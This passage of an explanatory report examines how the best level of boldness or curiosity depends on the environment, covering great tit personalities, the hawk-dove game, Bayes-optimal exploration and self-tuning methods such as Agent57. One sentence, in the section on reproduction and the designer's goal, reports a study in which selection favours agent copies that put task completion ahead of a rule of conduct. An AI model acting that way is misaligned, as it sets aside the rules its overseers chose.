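Wild animals of the same species also differ in how boldly they explore. Researchers measure this in great tits, a common European songbird, by releasing each bird alone into an unfamiliar room. *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, a study at Wytham Woods in England, contrasts bold, fast-exploring birds with shy, slow-exploring ones.

These differences are partly genetic, so selection can act on them. Dingemanse, Both and colleagues (2004), in *Fitness consequences of avian personalities in a fluctuating environment*, found that no type was consistently best. Adult survival depended on how a bird explored, but the effect reversed between years and was opposite in males and females. The reversals coincided with changes in the supply of beech nuts, which affects how strongly the birds compete. This is some of the most direct evidence that the best level of exploration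 depends on the environment, although a few years of observations can't show that beech nuts caused the reversals.

Changing conditions might also explain why both types persist, but they aren't always enough. Suppose bold birds multiply 1.5 times as fast as shy ones in some years, and the reverse is true in the rest. If the two types start in equal numbers and 55 years in a century favour bold birds, bold birds will outnumber shy ones by 58 to 1 at the end of the century. Both types persist for long only if the years balance almost exactly or something else protects the rarer type. Mouchet suggests another possibility, that birds of different exploration types divide their reproductive effort differently over their lives and do about equally well.

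### When other agents are the environment

If a disposition becomes less valuable as more agents adopt it, the rarer type has an advantage. The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s. Two animals want something worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk.

- If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, so each averages (V − C)/2.
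- If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0.
- If two doves meet, each averages V/2.

If a share h of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

dove: (1 − h)V/2.

These are equal when h = V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs change as follows:

| Share of hawks | Hawk's average | Dove's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
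| 80% | −1.6 | 0.4 |

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare, because they mostly meet doves, and worse when hawks are common, because they mostly fight each other. The population therefore settles at 40% hawks. This can mean that 40% of the animals are always hawks, or that each animal acts as a hawk 40% of the time. If the benefit of the prize is greater than the harm from an injury, hawks always do better and doves disappear.

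The best level of boldness therefore depends on how bold the other agents are, so a designer cannot work it out from the prize and the injury alone. A bold agent will do well when tested against cautious rivals, but the advantage disappears if enough other designers also make their agents bold.

A mixture of strategies can evolve even when agents don't interact. Govoni and colleagues report that in some of their simulations, evolution produced a range of strategies that did equally well. Differences between evolved agents therefore don't by themselves show that each is suited to a different environment.

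### Reproduction and the designer's goal

In the hawk-dove example, a population of doves would average a reward of 2 each, but selection leads to a population that averages 1.2. Selection favours dispositions that leave more copies than their rivals, and this can lower everyone's reward. A designer who wants high total reward shouldn't copy the dispositions that win this way.

The same problem arises when developers choose what to reward. Brennan and colleagues show that in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, selection favours copies that always put the task before the rule of conduct. Matching the rewards people give produces good conduct only to the extent that people reward it.

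The rule for choosing parents also matters, even if the score measures exactly what the designer wants. Robb and Hougen picked two agents at random and copied the one with the higher score. When they tried larger groups, of up to five, lucky risk-takers won too often and the population became risk-seeking. Suppose a gambler scores 180 or 0 with equal probability, while every other agent scores 100. The gambler's average score is only 90, but it wins half of its contests whatever the size of the group. If winners were chosen at random, it would also win half of its contests in a group of two, but only a fifth in a group of five, so in the larger group it wins two and a half times as often as it would by chance. A designer who trains many agents and keeps only the top scorer may therefore be selecting for risk-taking without intending to.

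## Can an agent learn the right setting for itself?

An agent that can find out which environment it is in doesn't need the right setting in advance. A single policy can be bold after one observation and cautious after another, so it might do as well in each environment as a policy designed for that environment. This is the strongest objection to the idea that the best disposition depends on the environment, and the door example shows that it is sometimes right. If the agent can read, without giving anything up, a sign that shows whether the door leads to high rewards (environment A) or ends the run (environment B), then opening the door only when the sign indicates A is the best policy in both environments, although no fixed probability of opening it is. But getting most clues requires giving something up, and some clues come too late to use.

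### Exploring without a curiosity setting

Suppose the door has a window instead of a sign. Looking through it takes one of the agent's 10 steps, earns nothing, and shows which environment this is. In A, the agent then opens the door on the second step and collects 3 on each of the remaining 8 steps, or 24 in total. In B, it stays on the safe path for 9 steps and collects 9. If A has probability p, the expected rewards are

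look first: 24p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 15p

open at once: 27p

stay on the path: 10.

A Bayes-optimal agent makes this comparison before every action. In Hutter's formula, it averages over everything it might see next, assumes it will take the best action after each possibility, and repeats this to the end of the run. The formula contains no novelty bonus or epsilon, so the agent looks through the window exactly when what it could learn is worth more than the step it gives up.

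| What the agent does | Value in A | Value in B | Probability of A at which this is Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the path | 10 | 10 | Below 0.07 |
| Looks first | 24 | 9 | 0.07 to 0.75 |
| Opens at once | 27 | 0 | Above 0.75 |
| Reads a free sign, if there is one | 27 | 10 | Any |

The agent therefore explores more or less depending on its circumstances, without anyone adjusting a setting. If the run lasts 100 steps instead of 10, the agent looks through the window whenever p is between about 0.005 and 0.97, because it has more to gain from the answer. If the view is misleading one time in five, and a second look would show the same thing, the range for a 10-step run shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.55.

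Looking first is still not the best choice in either environment, since opening at once earns 3 more in A and staying on the path earns 1 more in B. But its worst-case regret is only 3, less than half of the 6.3 that the best coin toss could guarantee without a window. A clue that lowers the agent's reward only slightly makes the conflict between A and B much smaller, but the conflict disappears only if getting the clue doesn't lower the reward at all.

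### What learning agents can guarantee

As described earlier, Hutter proved that if any single policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of a collection, the Bayesian agent's does too. He calls such policies self-optimising. The proof also shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose some policy's total reward falls at most L short of the best possible in every environment. The Bayesian agent has the highest average reward when environments are weighted by the prior, so its weighted average shortfall is also at most L. If the true environment has prior weight w, the agent's shortfall there is at most L/w. With L at 50 and w at 0.01, this is 5,000. The agent's average reward still approaches the best possible, but this may take a very long time if the weight is low.

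Self-optimising policies exist for environments where the agent sees the current state and can undo every mistake, but not for A and B without a window. If the agent discounts future rewards, it also has to look further and further ahead over time. An agent that always looks about 10 steps ahead will never run a test whose benefits take 50 steps to appear.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, place no conditions on the environments themselves but require a finite list of them (or a compact collection, which a finite list can approximate). For a list of environments without randomness, their agent works as follows:

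1. Among the environments that fit everything it has seen, it picks the one that offers the most reward.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment.
3. If an observation contradicts the environment it picked, it crosses that environment off and picks again.

Because the list is finite, there can be only finitely many contradictions. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the reward it expected. The true environment is still on the list and can't yield more reward than the one the agent picked, so the agent is acting optimally. With 10 environments, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value falls short of optimal by more than a tenth of the maximum possible value on at most 230 steps.

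When environments are random, observations seldom rule one out completely, so the agent drops an environment once the history is much less probable under it than under the best alternative, for example less than one hundredth as probable. With that threshold and 11 environments, the agent has at least a 90% chance of eventually getting, and staying, as close to optimal as we like.

Sunehag and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent has no such guarantee, even with a finite list and a positive weight on every environment. For example, if there is no window and the agent gives A a probability of 0.2, it stays on the path forever and never learns whether it is in A. The optimistic agent opens the door at once because it could get more in A. If it is in B, the run ends, but the agent still counts as optimal under the theorem, as agents in traps do under other asymptotic guarantees. Even with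 a window, it wouldn't look first, because looking only wastes a step in A. So optimism is itself a very bold disposition that suits collections of environments where the agent can survive being wrong.

### Tuning curiosity during training

Nobody can do the Bayes-optimal calculation for a video game, so designers give agents bonuses for novelty or surprise and look for ways to adjust them. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a bonus that persists can bias the final policy. Other methods learn the weight on the bonus from the agent's results.

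*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) treated the choice of a setting as a bandit problem. Its agent had 32 settings, each of which paired a weight on novelty with a discount factor. Settings with higher novelty weights had lower discount factors, and so shorter horizons. At the start of each round of an Atari game, a bandit algorithm picked a setting, which the agent used for the whole round. The algorithm then recorded the game's score, without the novelty bonus, as that setting's reward. Because the agent kept improving, old scores were a poor guide to how well a setting currently worked, so the algorithm used only the most recent rounds. During training, it picked a setting at random half the time.

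Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. Earlier agents had managed at most 52. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. Only part of the improvement came from self-tuning. When the researchers gave an older agent a bandit algorithm that chose only its discount factor, that agent beat the human score on 54 games instead of 52.

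The settings that scored best differed between games. In Hero, Agent57 generally did best with a high novelty weight and a short horizon throughout training. In Gravitar and James Bond, it did best with such settings early on, then with a lower novelty weight and a longer horizon. In Skiing, it soon settled on a very long horizon. An agent with that horizon fixed in advance also beat the human score in Skiing, but its learning became unstable across the full set of games. This is good evidence that no single setting suited all the games, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the novelty weight, because each novelty weight came with its own discount factor.

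*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor to Agent57 that learned far more quickly. In Alien, the successor scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion, though it reached 253,000 after 90 billion. An agent can therefore tune itself without learning as slowly as Agent57 did.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjusted the bonus continuously instead of picking from a list. They trained two policies, one on the game's score alone and one on (1 + α) × score + bonus. They then updated α as follows:

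new α = old α − step size × (score of the curious policy − score of the other policy).

Suppose α is 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the curious policy scores 2 points less than the other one, α rises to 1.2 and the bonus matters less. If it scores 2 points more, α falls to 0.8 and the bonus matters more.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games. An agent with a fixed bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring one with no bonus, so the fixed bonus didn't help overall. The self-tuning agent had a 65% chance of outscoring the agent with no bonus, and a 59% chance of outscoring one whose bonus shrank on the same schedule in every game. In most games α rose during training, so the bonus influenced the agent less. But in Carnival α fell towards the end of training, and the agent's score jumped at the same time.

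They also tried several fixed weights in each of a smaller set of games, which Taïga and colleagues had not done. A bonus about as large as the game's score helped in James Bond and hurt in Yars' Revenge. Researchers had classed James Bond as easy to explore, so that classification would have been a poor guide to the best weight. The self-tuning agent outperformed the fixed weights even when they chose a weight for each game, probably because the best weight changes during training. In games where a bonus is most useful, though, the agent did only about as well as with a fixed bonus.

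More recent methods adjust curiosity in finer detail. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to set the weight on surprise for each situation. The weight is higher where surprise tends to come before high outside reward. In simple grid worlds, they report faster and more stable learning than with fixed weights. *SuS* (2026) learns the weights on two intrinsic rewards during training.

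A rule can't learn the right setting from outside reward until the agent receives some. In one experiment in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents faced a penalty and could earn a reward of 1 by reaching a goal. No agent reached it in 20 million steps without a bonus for exploring, but agents with a bonus first reached it within a few thousand steps. An agent that started with no curiosity and increased it only after evidence that it needed more would have remained without curiosity for the whole run. The researchers tried several bonus weights and then used 0.03 in all their environments, so choosing the weight by hand is still current practice.

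### A simple rule for when to be curious

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, claim that the trade-off has a simple optimal solution. They define the value of an observation, E, by how much it changes the agent's memory. The agent compares the latest E with the latest reward R. It explores if

E − η > R,

where η is a boredom threshold, and otherwise seeks reward. For example, if a familiar machine has just paid 0.5 and η is 0.1, the agent explores as long as its observations are worth more than 0.6. When it explores, it always takes the action that it expects to teach it the most.

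*A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, bases the rule on a scheduling result. If two jobs take the same time and compete for one machine, doing the more valuable job first maximises total value. The proof assumes that the agent has unlimited time, that its actions have predictable effects, and that rewards are either 0 or 1 and never certain.

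The rule maximises a total that includes information as well as reward. Peterson and Verstynen conjecture that the two are equally important for survival, and they acknowledge that they replaced an unsolvable problem with a related one they can solve. Maximising both is a reasonable way to model an animal that values learning for its own sake, but a designer who cares only about reward can't use it to determine how much the agent should explore.

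The rule also needs an exchange rate between information and reward. Suppose an observation is worth 0.7, a machine pays 0.5 dollars, and η is 0.1. The agent explores, but if the designer records the same payment as 50 cents, it seeks reward instead. A Bayes-optimal agent would behave the same way in both cases. The exchange rate has the same effect as the weight on a novelty bonus, so the rule still contains a curiosity setting.

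Traps are a more serious problem. Peterson and Verstynen assume that learning never has negative value, and they prove that a curious agent of this kind visits every state at least once. Visiting every state helps in a maze but would be fatal in an environment with a deadly state. The rule also doesn't depend on how much time is left, so the agent may spend its last step learning something it can never use.

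Their simulations are more encouraging. The rule matched or slightly beat several standard methods in most of their bandit problems. It did much better when the best option's payoffs fell for the first 20 trials before recovering, because the early results steered the other methods away from that option. The rule also collected much more reward overall when the researchers gave each method 1,000 random combinations of settings. This suggests its settings need less careful tuning, at least in problems like these. But Peterson and Verstynen describe boredom as a parameter that the agent tunes to its environment, and say they cannot yet derive its best value.

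### What adaptation costs

An adaptive agent has to find out which kind of environment it is in, and Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, show that this can hurt its performance as much as the problem it was meant to avoid. They study bandit problems where the agent sees some context before each choice and has a list of rules for using it. A longer list is more likely to contain a good rule but requires more exploration.

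Suppose the short list has one rule, the long list has N rules, and the agent acts for T steps. If the agent knew which list to use, its regret would be about √T for the short list and √(T ln N) for the long one. With T at 10,000 and ln N at 100, these are 100 and 1,000. Ideally, an adaptive agent would achieve both figures without knowing which list it needed. Marinov and Zimmert prove that it can't. If its regret is C√T when the short list is enough, then in some environment its regret against the long list is at least about (ln N / C)√T. Ignoring constants, the options are as follows:

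| C | Regret if the short list is enough | Regret if the agent needs the long list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the agent does no better than if it had used the long list from the start. In the first row, it does as well as possible when the short list is enough, but can miss all of the possible gain when it isn't. This resembles Lattimore's trade-off between arms, except that the trade-off here is between kinds of environment. Marinov and Zimmert also give an algorithm that achieves any of these compromises, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof of the exact trade-off covers algorithms that choose a rule before looking at the context, but they also show that no algorithm of any kind can achieve the ideal in every environment.

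A racetrack example shows the reason. In each race, an agent can take a sure 0.55 or bet on one of two horses, and a winning bet pays 1. A thousand tipsters each name a horse. Either they are all guessing, so that a bet returns 0.5 on average, or one of them is right 60% of the time. If the agent takes the sure payment, it doesn't see the race and learns nothing. Marinov and Zimmert prove that finding out whether there is a good tipster takes about as many bets as finding out who he is, so the agent can't use a few bets to check whether to search for him. Ignoring constants, the search takes about 170 bets here, and if all the tipsters are guessing, each bet returns 0.05 less on average than the sure payment.

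This is a worst case, and an agent can adapt with much less loss. If the best arm changes from time to time, regardless of what the agent does, Marinov and Zimmert report that algorithms can adapt to an unknown number of changes with almost no extra loss. The extra loss returns if an adversary changes the best arm as soon as the agent has had time to find it, even if the adversary announces each change. They also note that other researchers have come close to the ideal when payoffs depend linearly on known features, but only with additional assumptions. Without such assumptions, *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits* (2021) proves that no algorithm can adapt to every level of difficulty at once, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same limit.

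Short runs make adaptation even harder. An algorithm that chooses among 32 settings needs 32 games to try each one once, so an agent that will play only 20 games would do better with a reasonable fixed setting.

Traps can end the run before the agent has learned anything. Agent57 could find out that a setting was too reckless because the game restarted after every death. If an agent with only one life tries 32 settings once each, and 8 of them each carry a 10% chance of a fatal accident while the rest are safe, it has only a 43% chance of surviving all the trials. Its own experience is therefore a poor way to learn how much risk to take, and the information has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, a mentor or the records of other agents.

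### Priors and tuning rules are dispositions too

The Bayes-optimal agent's prior affects its behaviour much as a curiosity parameter would. In the window example, raising p from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the agent look, and raising it to 0.8 makes the agent open the door without looking. All three agents act optimally given their beliefs, but the boldest (p = 0.8) earns the most in environment A and the most cautious (p = 0.05) earns the most in B. Under this report's definition, p is a setting of a disposition, and no value of it is best in every environment.

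Practical tuning rules also have settings that the designer must choose. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues had to choose 32 pairs of settings, the number of past rounds to consider, and how often to pick at random. Nguyen and Nguyen's agent learns a weight for each situation, but the designer sets an overall weight and the limits within which the learned weights can vary. Chen and colleagues used one starting value of α and one step size for all 61 games. The gains were less consistent when they switched to a different kind of curiosity bonus, and they suggest that the best values may depend on the bonus. A designer could add another rule to tune these numbers, but that rule would have settings as well. However many rules are added, the result is a single policy, so the theorem about buddy environments applies to it.

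Self-tuning can still help, because the new settings can matter much less than the old ones. One starting value of α worked across dozens of games, whereas no single fixed weight on the bonus did. In a 10-step run with a window, any prior between 0.07 and 0.75 leads the agent to look first, so a designer can be badly wrong about p without affecting what the agent does. For example, if the designer sets p at 0.5 when the true probability of A is 0.1, the mistake lowers the agent's average from 10 to 2.7 without a window, as calculated earlier. With a window, the agent looks first and averages 10.5, which is the most it could expect even with the right prior.
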